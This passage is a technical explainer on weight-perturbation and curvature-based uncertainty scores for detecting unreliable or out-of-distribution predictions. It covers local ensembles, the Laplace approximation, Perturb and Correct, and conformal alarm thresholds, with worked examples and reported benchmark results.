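Rescaling a ReLU network's neurons, which alters the effect of hidden noise, can also change the network's sensitivity to weight changes without changing its predictions. For example, the one-neuron network f(x) = a·relu(bx) gives x for positive x and 0 for negative x whether its weights (a, b) are (1, 1) or (10, 0.1).

At x = 1, the derivative with respect to a is b, and the derivative with respect to b is a, so the weight gradient has norm √(a² + b²), which is 1.41 for the first pair of weights and 10.0 for the second. With α = 0.1 and τ = 0.01, the exceedance probability is about one in a trillion for the first pair and 0.32 for the second. The prediction therefore looks stable in one network and fragile in the other, even though both networks compute the same function.

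With more than one neuron, rescaling can also change which inputs look unusual. The network

f(x) = a₁·relu(b₁x) + a₂·relu(−b₂x)

computes |x| when all four weights are 1. Its weight gradient has norm 1.41 at x = 1 and 2.83 at x = −2. Changing (a₁, b₁) to (10, 0.1) leaves the function as it was but raises the norm at x = 1 to 10.0, while the norm at x = −2 stays at 2.83. The two inputs have swapped places, so rescaling can change an AUROC too.

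This argument first became prominent in a debate about flat minima, solutions where small weight changes barely raise the training loss. Many researchers expected flat minima to generalize better. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed that rescaling a ReLU network's weights can move it to an arbitrarily sharper minimum without changing its predictions. *Positively Scale-Invariant Flatness of ReLU Neural Networks* (2019) describes this rescaling with a separate factor for each hidden neuron.

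Neuron rescaling becomes a practical problem when a tester compares two networks or copies τ from one to another. It can also arise when deployment software rewrites the weights, for instance by merging a normalization layer into the layer next to it. A tester who works with a single trained network does not face the problem as long as its weights stay the same.

### Noise in proportion to the weights

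One reply is to scale the noise to each weight, so that a weight w gets noise with standard deviation τ|w|. In the one-neuron network, the noise on a then changes the prediction by about τabx times a standard normal number, and so does the noise on b. The total change has a standard deviation of about √2·τabx, which is the same for both pairs of weights because ab is 1 in each. The result also holds for larger ReLU networks, because multiplying a weight by a random factor and rescaling its neuron produce the same weight in either order.

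Even when the noise is scaled by layer, rescaling a single neuron can change the measured sensitivity. Suppose the noise on each weight of the |x| network is proportional to the norm of its layer's weights. At x = 1, the prediction then changes with a standard deviation of 2τ when all the weights are 1, and 10.1τ after rescaling the first neuron. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) points out more generally that rescaling single neurons can still change the measures researchers proposed as fixes, and calls the problem unsolved.

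Noise in proportion to each weight can give familiar inputs high scores just because their predictions are large. In the one-neuron network, abx is the prediction, so the score is √2·τ times the prediction. An input with a prediction of 1,000 would get 100 times the score of an input with a prediction of 10, even if both were familiar. Dropout at prediction time had the same weakness. Another drawback is that weights of exactly zero receive no noise, although a different training run might have given them other values.

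A tester could also put the network into a standard form before adding ordinary noise, by rescaling every neuron so that its incoming and outgoing weights have equal norms. Equivalent networks would then get the same noise. In the one-neuron example with ab = 1, this means setting a = b, which minimizes the norm √(a² + b²). *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) finds that, for networks that fit their training data exactly, rescaling can make a common measure of sharpness grow without limit, and that this measure is a convex function of each rescaling factor. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (Miyagawa, 2026) takes a more abstract approach, treating all the rescaled versions of a network as a single point and measuring flatness in the space of those points.

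### Reproducing an input change with a weight change

Input noise and weight noise are more closely related than they look. The first layer of a typical network multiplies the input by a weight matrix W. Changing the input from x to x + δ changes the result by Wδ. The weight change

ΔW = Wδxᵀ/‖x‖²

has exactly the same effect at x, because xᵀx = ‖x‖² and so ΔW·x = Wδ. The only requirement is that x isn't zero. For example, let W be the single row (3, 4), x = (2, 1) and δ = (0.1, 0). The input change adds 0.3 to the result. The formula gives ΔW = (0.12, 0.06), which adds 0.12 × 2 + 0.06 × 1 = 0.3.

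This weight change is tailored to one input. At another input x′ it adds Wδ(xᵀx′)/‖x‖², which is zero if x′ is perpendicular to x. There may also be no input change that has the same effect as a given weight change, such as raising the constant offset in the output layer by 1, which raises every prediction by 1.

Independent noise with standard deviation τ on the first layer's weights W changes each entry of Wx with standard deviation τ‖x‖, which grows with the length of the input. Noise on the input changes these entries by an amount that doesn't depend on x. This is why weight noise singled out the remote input x = 100 in the model f(x) = 3x and input noise did not. For the same reason, weight noise can flag a photograph just because it is bright.

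There is also an inequality between the two sensitivities. Let u be the gradient of the prediction with respect to the first layer's results. By the chain rule, the input gradient is Wᵀu, and the gradient with respect to W is uxᵀ, which has norm ‖u‖‖x‖. It follows that

‖∇_x f‖ ≤ ‖W‖₂ × ‖∇_W f‖/‖x‖.

For inputs of similar length, a prediction that barely responds to changes in the weights W can't respond strongly to changes in the input x. Miyagawa uses a version of this argument to prove that flat solutions limit average input sensitivity. The average covers only the training inputs, because flatness is measured on them, so the theorem doesn't limit sensitivity at an OOD input.

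### CUPID

In *CUPID*, Xu and Fan (2026) use a similar construction to motivate a method that perturbs hidden features. They reproduce an input change by changing each first-layer weight by the same proportion as its input, which works only if no component of the input is zero. They then argue that the largest input change that leaves the prediction almost unchanged can serve as a proxy for uncertainty about the weights.

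The construction doesn't support such a strong conclusion. If the prediction hardly changes, the original weights give almost the same one. The construction also includes no check that the altered weights still fit the training data, so they may not be weights that training could have produced.

The method adds a small module to a trained network. The module takes the features at one layer and returns altered ones. It is trained to change the features as much as possible while keeping the network's prediction the same. On a new input, the score is how much the prediction changes when the altered features replace the originals. Xu and Fan describe this score as sensitivity (the network's response to a feature change) times deviation (the size of that change). A second output of the module estimates the variance of the answer directly.

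One test of OOD detection used a classifier trained to find glaucoma in eye photographs. Against two other collections of eye photographs, the sensitivity score reached AUROCs of 0.877 and 0.978, compared with 0.733 and 0.869 for MC-dropout. Without the reward for moving the features, the sensitivity score still reached 0.839 and 0.977. Most of the performance must therefore come from something other than the search for large harmless changes, perhaps the module's failure to preserve predictions on images unlike its training data.

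The regression test used ESRGAN, a super-resolution network. The table gives the correlation between uncertainty and absolute error across pixels for two sets of photographs.

| Score | Set14 | BSDS100 |
|---|---|---|
| CUPID, learned variance | 0.527 | 0.536 |
| Rotating the input | 0.490 | 0.465 |
| CUPID, sensitivity | 0.449 | 0.464 |
| Input noise | 0.354 | 0.353 |
| Hidden noise | 0.293 | 0.293 |
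| Prediction-time dropout | 0.271 | 0.397 |

CUPID's sensitivity score beat random noise in either place, but rotating the image did as well or better without any training. On brain scans, which look very different from the photographs ESRGAN was trained on, the sensitivity score did best, ahead of rotation at 0.598. The rotation figures need some caution, because Upadhyay and colleagues found almost no correlation for such transformations with SRGAN on the same Set14 photographs.

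### TULiP on image classifiers

For each image, *TULiP* makes 10 copies of the network, adds independent noise with standard deviation 0.005 to every weight, and averages the squared change in the raw class scores. Dividing this average by the noise variance gives an estimate of the squared norm of the scores' gradient with respect to the weights, summed over the classes. The raw scores are computed before the softmax, so they resemble the outputs of a multi-output regression network.

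This plain weight sensitivity was a poor detector. With a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, it was only slightly higher for OOD images than for familiar ones. *TULiP* works better because it subtracts a second quantity, the change in the scores when all the weights move 4% further from their expected starting values. The distance between the starting and final weights carries some information about the training data, and *TULiP*'s theory uses it to estimate how much an input has in common with that data. The subtraction raised the AUROC on very unfamiliar images by over 15%.

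*TULiP* uses the corrected sensitivity to set the spread of the perturbed class scores. It then converts these scores to probabilities, averages them and takes the entropy, which is high when the probability is spread over many classes. Because the final score also depends on the classifier's own probabilities, the fair comparison is with the entropy of the unperturbed network. On the largest test, based on ImageNet, the AUROC rose from 0.766 with that baseline to 0.784 with *TULiP* for OOD images similar to the training set, and from 0.862 to 0.889 for dissimilar ones. The gains on three smaller data sets ranged from 0.002 to 0.014.

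The full method relies on class probabilities, which a plain regression network doesn't produce, so these results are weak evidence of how well it would work for regression. The one regression test used a toy curve and an idealized, infinitely wide network. In that test, the theoretical bound behind *TULiP* followed the spread of the exact ensemble, but this version of the bound requires the training data.

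### Failure detection in robots

*Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee and Har, 2026) tests weight noise on vision-language-action models. These models take camera images, the robot's current position and a written instruction, and output the next several movements as continuous numbers.

Adding independent noise to every weight of such a large model takes a lot of memory. Lee and Har instead change selected weight matrices by

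ΔW = (s/√d_in) ABᵀ,

where s sets the strength, d_in is the number of columns of W, and A and B are narrow matrices of standard normal numbers with r = 64 columns each. For a matrix of 2,048 by 2,048 weights, this takes about 262,000 random numbers instead of 4.2 million. Each weight's noise has standard deviation s√(r/d_in). To first order, the expected variance of the output is the same as for independent noise of that size, so the saving doesn't change what the test measures on average.

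The researchers ran the original model alongside four copies with randomly changed weights, keeping the same four sets of changes throughout an attempt. The robot followed the original model. The score at each moment was the variance of the proposed movements across the five models, averaged over a short window. An attempt's score was the highest value this average reached. Some models also use random numbers to generate movements, and the researchers held those numbers fixed so that only the weights differed.

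The main experiment covered 6,000 simulated attempts in 12 groups, with changes to object positions, scenes or object appearance. AUROC here measures how well the score separates failed attempts from successful ones, not OOD inputs from in-distribution ones.

| Method | Average AUROC, simulation | AUROC, real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Weight noise | 0.866 | 0.862 |
| Entropy of sampled positions | 0.843 | 0.716 |
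| Variance of sampled movements | 0.814 | 0.803 |
| Novelty detector (RND) | 0.736 | 0.948 |

Weight noise had a higher AUROC than the variance of sampled movements in all 12 groups. That variance comes from rerunning the unaltered model with new random numbers. Compared with the entropy of the sampled positions, weight noise had a higher AUROC in six groups and a lower one in the other six. Its AUROC ranged from 0.640 to 0.961. A single altered copy was nearly as good as four, with an average AUROC of 0.852, probably because the score already averages over many movements and moments.

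The real robot had to put a cup in a box and was tested with a black cup instead of the green one used in training. The best method was RND, which measures how unfamiliar the model's internal features are and needs examples of successful attempts. The ranking of the methods is uncertain because there were only 20 failures and 30 successes.

Using the highest score in each attempt could make all of these methods look better than they are. On the real robot, an attempt counted as a failure if the task was unfinished after 35 rounds of planning, so many failures lasted longer than the successes and had more chances to reach a high score. Comparing scores after the same number of rounds would remove this bias.

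The best noise strength varied widely. In simulation, it was 0.6 for the main model and 0.05 for a second one. After the main model was retrained on the real robot, its AUROC on 30 trial runs with the familiar green cup was 0.750 at a strength of 0.10, 0.655 at 0.20 and 0.400 at 0.30. Only 10 of those runs were failures, so 0.400 is not clearly different from chance, but the signal had plainly disappeared by 0.30, half the best strength in simulation. Lee and Har tuned the strength using recorded failures, which someone testing a newly downloaded model would not have.

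## Weight changes that leave the training fit intact

When random weight noise spoils a network's fit to the training data, the new prediction is not a credible alternative to the original. A test for underdetermination therefore needs fit-preserving weight changes, which leave the training loss almost unchanged. If a small one changes a prediction a lot, the training data did not determine that prediction.

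### Two inputs that look equally sensitive

A linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is trained only on points with x₁ = x₂, namely (1, 1) with label 2 and (2, 2) with label 4. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit these points perfectly. If training ends at the weights (1, 1), the model predicts 0 at the input (1, −1). Changing the weights to (3, −1) fits the training data equally well but changes that prediction to 4.

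The training data do not constrain one direction in weight space, which raises w₁ and lowers w₂ by the same amount. The unit vector in this direction is (1, −1)/√2. The gradient of a linear model's prediction with respect to its weights is the input x, so a step of length 1 in this direction changes the prediction by x·(1, −1)/√2.

| Measure | At input (1, 1) | At input (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
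| Standard deviation under independent weight noise | √2·τ | √2·τ |
| Change per unit step in the undecided direction | 0 | √2 |

Input noise and ordinary weight noise give the two inputs the same score. Only weight changes that preserve the training fit show which of the two predictions the training data determined.

### Flat directions of the training loss

The directions in weight space that the training data leave undecided can be found from the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights. At a minimum of the loss the first derivatives are zero, so a small weight change Δ raises the loss by about ½ΔᵀHΔ. Let v₁, v₂, … be perpendicular unit eigenvectors of H, with eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … in decreasing order. A small step of length s along v_j raises the loss by about ½λ_j s². A direction is called flat if its eigenvalue is close to zero.

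If the loss in the example is half the sum of squared errors, H has eigenvalues of 10 along (1, 1)/√2 and 0 along (1, −1)/√2. A step of 0.1 along the first direction raises the loss by 0.05, while the same step along the second leaves it unchanged.

Large networks have many flat directions. When a network fits its training data exactly under this loss, H is the sum of g_i g_iᵀ over the training examples, where g_i is the weight gradient at example i. Each example can add at most one curved direction, so a single-output network with a million weights and 10,000 training examples has at least 990,000 flat directions. Miani, Beretta and Hauberg (2024), in *Sketched Lanczos uncertainty score*, make the same count for the generalized Gauss-Newton matrix, a common substitute for H that omits a term that depends on the remaining training errors. A thesis, *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking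 of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026), proposes linearizing the network in its weights and then drawing random models from the flat directions only.

### Local ensembles

Madras and colleagues call their test local ensembles, because it imitates an ensemble of networks close to the trained one. It works as follows.

1. Find the m directions v₁, …, v_m in which the training loss curves most.
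2. At a new input x, compute the weight gradient g of the prediction.
3. Subtract the parts of g that lie along those directions, which leaves r = g − (v₁·g)v₁ − … − (v_m·g)v_m.
4. Use the length of r as the score E_m(x).

In the linear example with m = 1, the gradient at (1, 1) lies entirely along the curved direction, so the score is 0. The gradient at (1, −1) is perpendicular to that direction, so nothing is subtracted and the score is √2.

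For a million weights, H has a trillion entries, too many to store. The Lanczos iteration only needs products of H with a vector, which automatic differentiation can compute without forming H. It starts from a random vector, repeatedly multiplies by H, and makes each new vector perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Multiplying by H stretches a vector most in the directions of strongest curvature, so the iteration finds those directions first. It doesn't need to find the flat directions, because they are all the directions perpendicular to the m curved ones.

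Memory is the main limit. In their largest experiment, Madras and colleagues computed 3,000 directions for a network with 1.37 million weights, or 4.1 billion numbers, which take up about 16 gigabytes. The tester needs the training data only to compute the directions. Each new input then takes one gradient and m dot products.

The score is proportional to the standard deviation of the linearized prediction under random weight changes that preserve the training fit. To prove this, let γ be a random weight change with mean zero and covariance τ²I, and let P be the matrix that removes the m curved directions from a vector. The fit-preserving part of γ is Pγ, which changes the linearized prediction by g·(Pγ). Because P is symmetric, this equals (Pg)·γ, which has variance τ²‖Pg‖². Pg is the vector r from step 3, and its norm is the score E_m(x), so the standard deviation is τE_m(x).

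The proof covers only small weight changes. A real network's prediction is not linear in its weights, and the loss may start to curve farther out along a direction that is flat at the trained weights. Rescaling neurons can still change the size of the score, as it does with unrestricted weight noise, but it can't turn a zero score into a positive one if the loss is exactly flat in all the remaining directions.

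The choice of m determines which directions are treated as flat. In the linear example, m = 0 gives ordinary weight sensitivity, which is √2 at both inputs, and m = 2 gives 0 everywhere because the subtraction also removes the direction that the training data don't determine. The obvious choice for this two-weight model is m = 1, but the eigenvalues of a real network shrink gradually, with no clear gap between curved and flat directions. The score includes changes that would damage the fit if m is too small, and misses some that the data don't rule out if m is too large. One Lanczos run also yields the scores for every smaller m, so trying many values takes little extra computation, but picking the one with the best AUROC requires known OOD inputs.

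### The Laplace approximation

An older method also uses the curvature of the loss. The Laplace approximation treats the weights as uncertain and gives them a normal distribution centered on the trained values, with covariance H⁻¹. The weights then vary most where the loss is flattest. For a linearized network with p weights, the variance of the prediction is

gᵀH⁻¹g = (v₁·g)²/λ₁ + … + (v_p·g)²/λ_p.

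Eigenvalues near zero make this sum unreliable. If the true eigenvalue is 0.000001 and the estimate is 0.000002, its term is half as large as it should be, and such terms can dominate the total. In the linear example the second eigenvalue is exactly zero, so H has no inverse.

The usual remedy is damping, which replaces H with H + αI. With α = 1, the variance is 0.18 at (1, 1) and 2 at (1, −1). With α = 0.01, it is 0.20 and 200. The variance is larger at (1, −1) in both cases, as it should be, but its value there is 2/α, which depends only on the user's choice of α. In Bayesian terms, α is the strength of the user's belief before training that the weights are small.

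With damping, the Laplace variance is closely related to the local-ensemble score, as Miani and colleagues point out. Multiplying the damped variance by α gives each squared component (v_j·g)² the factor α/(λ_j + α), which is near 1 where λ_j is far below α and near 0 where it is far above. Damped Laplace therefore reduces the contribution of curved directions gradually, while local ensembles drop the first m entirely. Madras and colleagues write that Laplace methods break down when predictions are underdetermined. The criticism is fair for the undamped formula, but the damped one ranks the two inputs in the example correctly.

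### Resampling the training data

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new training sets from the old one with replacement, training a model on each and measuring how much the predictions vary. Schulam and Saria (2019), in *Can You Trust This Prediction?*, approximate this without any retraining. They use influence functions, which estimate how the trained weights would move if one training example counted slightly more or less. For squared error and many training examples, the resulting variance is about

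r₁²(gᵀH⁻¹g₁)² + … + r_n²(gᵀH⁻¹g_n)²,

where r_i is the model's error on training example i. An example contributes most if the model fits it badly and its weight gradient resembles the one at the new input. *Ribbon* (2026) uses a similar approximation with continuous random weights on the examples instead of whole-number counts.

Near-zero curvature makes H⁻¹ unstable here too. Schulam and Saria add enough damping to raise the smallest eigenvalue to at least 1, but damping has a worse side effect in this formula than in Laplace's. Suppose the two training labels in the linear example are 2.2 and 3.9 instead of 2 and 4. The weights (1, 1) are still a best fit, with errors of 0.2 and 0.1. With light damping, the formula gives a standard deviation of about 0.057 at (1, 1) and exactly 0 at (1, −1), even though the training data don't determine the prediction at (1, −1). The result is 0 because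 every resampled data set has x₁ = x₂, so none of them requires a change in w₁ − w₂.

Actual retraining can hide the gap in the same way. If the training loss also penalizes the squared size of the weights, the best fit in this example always has w₁ = w₂. Every member of a deep ensemble trained to that optimum would then predict 0 at (1, −1), even though the training data do not constrain that prediction.

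Resampling is better suited to finding noisy regions. Nodet and George (2026), in *Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions*, compared two variance estimates on California house prices. One resembles the Laplace variance and assumes that labels are equally noisy everywhere. It was high for districts far from the training data. The other, a jackknife, sums the squared changes in a prediction when each training example is left out in turn. It was high where prices were noisier.

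This may explain why resampling did well in Schulam and Saria's tests. On eight regression data sets, they used each score to detect errors above a tolerance, and resampling had a higher AUROC than damped Laplace for most data sets and tolerances. On the power-plant data, no method reached an AUROC of 0.56. The test inputs came from the same data as the training inputs, so large errors could easily come from noise or a poor local fit, and the Laplace variance accounts for neither.

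### How well local ensembles work

Madras and colleagues checked whether their local-ensemble score matches the spread of an actual ensemble. On each of four tabular data sets, they trained 20 networks that differed only in the random seed. For each test input, they compared the average of the 20 local-ensemble scores with the standard deviation of the 20 predictions. The correlation was 0.87 for wine quality, 0.76 for both Boston house prices and abalone age, and 0.50 for diabetes progression. These results are encouraging for a method that needs only one network, but averaging 20 scores removes some noise that a single network's score would contain. The test also compared the scores with disagreement between networks, not with prediction error.

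On the noisy sine curve, the score detected inputs outside the two training intervals with an AUROC above 0.90 with only two directions removed. AUROC was highest at m = 10. At larger m, the iteration began to remove directions in which the ensemble varied.

The score in the sine experiment used the gradient of the loss instead of the prediction. The loss gradient depends on the unknown answer, so the researchers took the smallest score over ten possible answers between −1 and 1. For squared error, this multiplies the prediction-gradient score by a number proportional to the distance between the prediction and the nearest of the ten answers. That distance is at most 0.11 for a prediction between −1 and 1 but grows without limit outside that range. Some of the AUROC may therefore come from predictions outside that range, which are easy to detect without a Hessian.

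A test with broken collinearity is closer to the linear example. The researchers added features to the four tabular data sets, each a weighted average of two existing features. In the OOD inputs they drew the new features independently, so each value was ordinary by itself but did not match the two original features. Local ensembles detected these inputs better than three methods based on the distance to the nearest familiar input, measured in the inputs, in all the hidden activations or in the last hidden layer. The advantage held for every number of added features and with moderate noise in them. This is the best evidence for the method in regression, because the experiment created the kind of gap that the score should detect.

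The results were much worse on a classification task using CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The training set contained only photographs in which the label matched a second attribute, so that, for example, all the men and none of the women wore eyeglasses. The classifiers misclassified 90% to 98% of the mismatched photographs, compared with 1% to 6% of the matched ones. The table shows the AUROC for detecting the mismatched photographs.

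| Score | Male / eyeglasses | Male / hat | Attractive / eyeglasses | Attractive / hat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local ensembles, prediction gradient | 0.364 | 0.544 | 0.519 | 0.582 |
| Local ensembles, loss gradient | 0.770 | 0.684 | 0.454 | 0.456 |
| One minus the highest class probability | 0.738 | 0.677 | 0.461 | 0.433 |
| Distance to the nearest image | 0.561 | 0.550 | 0.521 | 0.547 |

The loss-gradient scores closely follow the classifier's own confidence. Madras and colleagues attribute this to the chain rule, which makes the loss gradient a product of the prediction gradient and a factor that depends on the class probability. The prediction-gradient scores are therefore more relevant to regression, and their performance ranges from worse than chance to slightly better. The researchers suggest that some of the networks may not have been close enough to a minimum, because their Hessians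 had sizable negative eigenvalues.

Later comparisons were also mixed. *Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Sharma, Azizan and Pavone, 2021) introduced SCOD, a version of the damped Laplace score that estimates the curved directions from compressed copies of the training gradients. Sharma and colleagues tested it on three regression tasks, including wine quality, with red wines as training data and white wines as OOD inputs. SCOD often matched a deep ensemble of five networks. Local ensembles had a lower AUROC in many of the tests, especially on 50,000 images from a camera on an aircraft's wing. Sharma and colleagues suspect that small random batches of data gave poor estimates of the curved directions.

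Miani and colleagues tested local ensembles with only enough memory for three vectors as long as the weight list. For a small classifier trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits, the AUROC was 0.80. Compressing the vectors, so that more of them fit into the same memory and more directions could be removed, raised this to 0.94. Removing more directions didn't help with another small classifier, which was trained on digits and tested on clothing. The AUROC there was 0.27 without compression and 0.26 with it, compared with 0.94 for a deep ensemble.

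### Perturb, then correct

Eleanor Quint's *Perturb and Correct*, first posted in May 2026, makes a random weight change and then repairs the training fit, without computing a Hessian.

1. Choose a hidden layer and add random noise to its weights. The main experiments restrict this noise to 20 random directions.
2. Run a set of familiar inputs, the calibration set, through both the original and the altered layer.
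3. Refit the weights and offsets of the next layer by least squares, so that it turns the altered activations back into the results it gave originally. A penalty keeps the new weights close to the old ones.
4. Repeat with new noise to build a collection of altered networks, typically 50.
5. Run a new input through all of them and measure how much their predictions differ.

The calibration inputs need no labels, because the targets in step 3 come from the original network.

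Suppose that the two inputs in the linear example are hidden activations, which the next layer adds with weights (1, 1), and that the noise turns the first activation into x₁ + 0.1x₂. Without a repair, the prediction at (1, 1) rises from 2 to 2.1, and the prediction at (1, −1) falls from 0 to −0.1. The smallest change to the next layer that restores the fit on the training points, where x₁ = x₂, gives it the weights 0.950 and 0.955. The prediction at (1, 1) is then 2 again, but the prediction at (1, −1), which is off the training line, is still about −0.1.

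Quint proves a bound on what remains after the repair. Let a be the altered activations at a new input, with an extra 1 for the offset, and let the rows of A be the same quantities for the calibration inputs. The leverage of the new input is

h(x) = aᵀ(AᵀA + λI)⁻¹a,

where λ is the strength of the penalty. Leverage is small when the calibration set contains many activations like a, and large when a points in a direction that the set hardly covers. The change that remains in the next layer's results is at most

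‖Θ‖₂ × [d(x) + D√h(x)],

where Θ holds the layer's original weights and offsets, d(x) is the size of the activation change at x, and D is the combined size of the activation changes over the calibration set. To see why, note that the refit in effect predicts the activation change at x from a weighted sum of the changes at the calibration inputs and cancels the predicted part. The size of those weights is at most √h(x), and the triangle inequality gives the rest.

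In the linear example with λ = 0.01 and no offset, the leverage at (1, 1) is 0.2 and the bound is 0.28, while the actual change is practically zero. At (1, −1), the leverage is 181, the bound is 4.4 and the actual change is 0.1. The bound is therefore loose, and because it is only an upper limit, high leverage makes disagreement possible but not certain. An OOD input can still get a low score if its activations vary in the same way as those in the calibration set.

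The method also uses larger weight changes than the local-ensemble proof covers. Quint found that a linear approximation was accurate to within 10% only for weight changes 30 to 300 times smaller than those in the experiments. In an ImageNet classifier with the same random perturbations, the repair raised the AUROC from 0.725 to 0.765 for OOD images similar to the training set and from 0.844 to 0.879 for dissimilar ones.

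### Predicting robot motion

The main regression test used MuJoCo, a physics simulator for robotics. In each of 11 simulated environments, networks learned from recordings of a skilled controller to predict how a robot moves. The OOD data came from robots that took random actions. Quint tuned every method on in-distribution data only, a stricter rule than many of the earlier experiments used. The table shows five of the environments. The rank correlation is the Spearman correlation between the predicted variance and the squared error on the random-action data.

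| Environment | AUROC: Perturb and Correct / deep ensemble / Laplace | Rank correlation with error: same order |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.993 / 0.579 / 0.401 | 0.31 / 0.09 / 0.20 |
| Hopper | 0.979 / 0.903 / 0.641 | 0.73 / 0.52 / 0.38 |
| Swimmer | 0.990 / 0.998 / 0.988 | 0.64 / 0.48 / −0.21 |
| Reacher | 0.983 / 0.971 / 0.926 | 0.70 / 0.85 / 0.79 |
| Humanoid | 0.837 / 0.285 / 0.251 | 0.71 / 0.76 / 0.76 |

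Among six methods, *Perturb and Correct* had the highest AUROC in nine of the 11 environments and the highest rank correlation in seven. The deep ensemble had the highest rank correlation in the other four. On Ant, *Perturb and Correct* detected random-action inputs almost perfectly but ranked their errors poorly.

*Perturb and Correct* used 50 networks for its own method but only five for the deep ensemble, so the comparison is uneven. For a single output, a variance estimated from five networks has a sampling error of about 71%, compared with 20% for 50 networks. Training 50 separate networks would have taken 47 to 62 times as long in the three environments that Quint timed. The results therefore favor the new method when computing time is limited, but they don't show which method is better with equal numbers of networks.

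Two other details limit what the results imply for a plain regression model. The MuJoCo networks output a variance with each prediction, and the OOD score combined that variance with the disagreement between networks, whereas a plain network would supply only the disagreement. The averaged prediction was also less accurate than the deep ensemble's on familiar data in some environments. For a running robot called HalfCheetah, its root-mean-square error was 1.78, compared with 1.32 for the ensemble. A tester can avoid that loss of accuracy by keeping the original network's prediction and using the altered copies only for the warning.

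The Humanoid result is doubtful. In a separate study in the same paper, which used 27 random seeds instead of 10, the method's AUROC on Humanoid was 0.343, which is worse than chance. The paper attributes the difference to separate runs and a different way of combining them.

Quint also ran SCOD on the same trained networks. Its average AUROC over the 11 environments was 0.512, compared with 0.920 for *Perturb and Correct*. On Hopper it was 0.028, so SCOD gave nearly all the random-action inputs lower scores than the familiar ones. These results differ sharply from Sharma and colleagues' own. One possible cause, which neither paper tested, is that SCOD measures a change in the prediction relative to the network's predicted variance. If the network predicts a much larger variance for unfamiliar movements, the score falls when it should rise. A regression network that doesn't output a variance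 would not have this problem.

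## Turning a sensitivity score into a tested warning

A sensitivity of 0.3 may be high for one model and low for another. To use the score as a warning, a tester needs a threshold for raising an alarm and evidence that the alarm identifies bad predictions.

### Setting the threshold

1. Choose what to perturb, the noise level σ or τ and the number of draws K, and keep them fixed from then on.
2. Collect n familiar inputs that played no part in training the model or choosing these settings. This calibration set needs no labels.
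3. Compute the sensitivity score of every calibration input.
4. Choose an acceptable false-alarm rate α, such as 5%, and set the threshold at the matching quantile of the calibration scores.
5. Test the alarm on several kinds of shift that had no influence on the earlier steps.

*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) gives an exact rule for step 4. If k of the n calibration scores are at least as high as the new input's score, the input's conformal p-value is (k + 1)/(n + 1). The alarm goes off if this p-value is at most α. With 199 calibration inputs and α = 5%, the alarm goes off when k is 9 or less, since (9 + 1)/200 = 0.05.

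This rule limits the false-alarm rate because a new input from the same source as the calibration set is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking. The alarm goes off for the top ten places, so the probability of a false alarm is 10/200, or 5%. This holds for any score, so using too few random draws makes a sensitivity score less useful but does not raise the false-alarm rate, as long as every input gets the same number of draws, K.

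The calibration inputs and the new input must be exchangeable, meaning that swapping them would not change any probabilities. Training inputs usually don't meet this condition, because a network can be less sensitive near them, as Novak and colleagues found. A threshold based on them would then be too low and cause too many false alarms. Sensor readings that drift over time don't meet it either, so a threshold set in January may not suit familiar inputs in July.

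The 5% is also an average over the calibration sets a tester might have collected. The false-alarm rate for any one set follows a Beta distribution, as Bates, Candès and colleagues explain in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021). With 199 calibration inputs, its standard deviation is 1.5 percentage points, so a rate of 7% would not be surprising. With 1,999 inputs, it is 0.5 points. Lower rates require more data. With 1,600 inputs, an alarm set to 1% could still have a true rate above 1.5%. Bates and colleagues offer a correction that makes the p-values valid at every threshold for at least 90% of calibration sets. With 1,000 calibration inputs, it raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038.

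The quantile doesn't guarantee that the alarm will detect OOD inputs. If the tester replaced the sensitivity score with a random number, the alarm would still go off for 5% of familiar inputs, but it would catch only 5% of OOD inputs. The quantile also doesn't limit the size of the errors the alarm misses, because the calibration set contains no true answers. A knee scan with a low Lipschitz ratio wouldn't set off the alarm, even if the prediction had a large error.

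False alarms may also cluster in one part of the data. In the titration example, suppose 4% of familiar inputs lie on the steep part of the curve near 50 mL and have the highest sensitivities. An alarm with an overall false-alarm rate of 5% would then go off for all of them, but for only about 1% of the other familiar inputs.

### How many alarms are correct

Suppose a model makes 10,000 predictions, of which 100 are unreliable as Altieri and colleagues define it, meaning that an error above the user's limit is too likely. The alarm catches 80 of these. It also goes off for 5% of the 9,900 reliable predictions, which adds 495 false alarms. Only 80 of the 575 alarms, or 14%, are correct.

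If 1,000 of the 10,000 predictions were unreliable and the alarm worked equally well, there would be 800 correct alarms and 450 false ones, so 64% would be correct. In general, if a share π of predictions is unreliable, the alarm catches a share T of them and goes off for a share F of the rest, then

share of alarms that are correct = πT/(πT + (1 − π)F).

For half of the alarms to be correct when 1% of predictions are unreliable and T is 80%, F would have to fall from 5% to 0.8%. Raising the threshold enough to achieve this would probably also reduce T. Calibration controls the alarm rate on familiar inputs, some of which have unreliable predictions. It doesn't set F exactly, because F covers all reliable predictions, including those on OOD inputs. Measuring F and T requires knowing the true answers.

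This problem is well known in computer security, where attacks are a tiny share of network traffic. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, repeats Stefan Axelsson's 2000 argument that intrusion detection needs a very low false-alarm rate, and finds that researchers still lack a clear idea of how low. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) measured the effect for one detector on three data sets. In one set, all the cases were of the kind the detector was meant to find, and all its detections were correct. In another, 82% of cases were of that kind, and 91% of detections were correct. In the third, only 10.5% were, and 18.3% of detections were correct, compared with the 17.7% predicted by the formula above.

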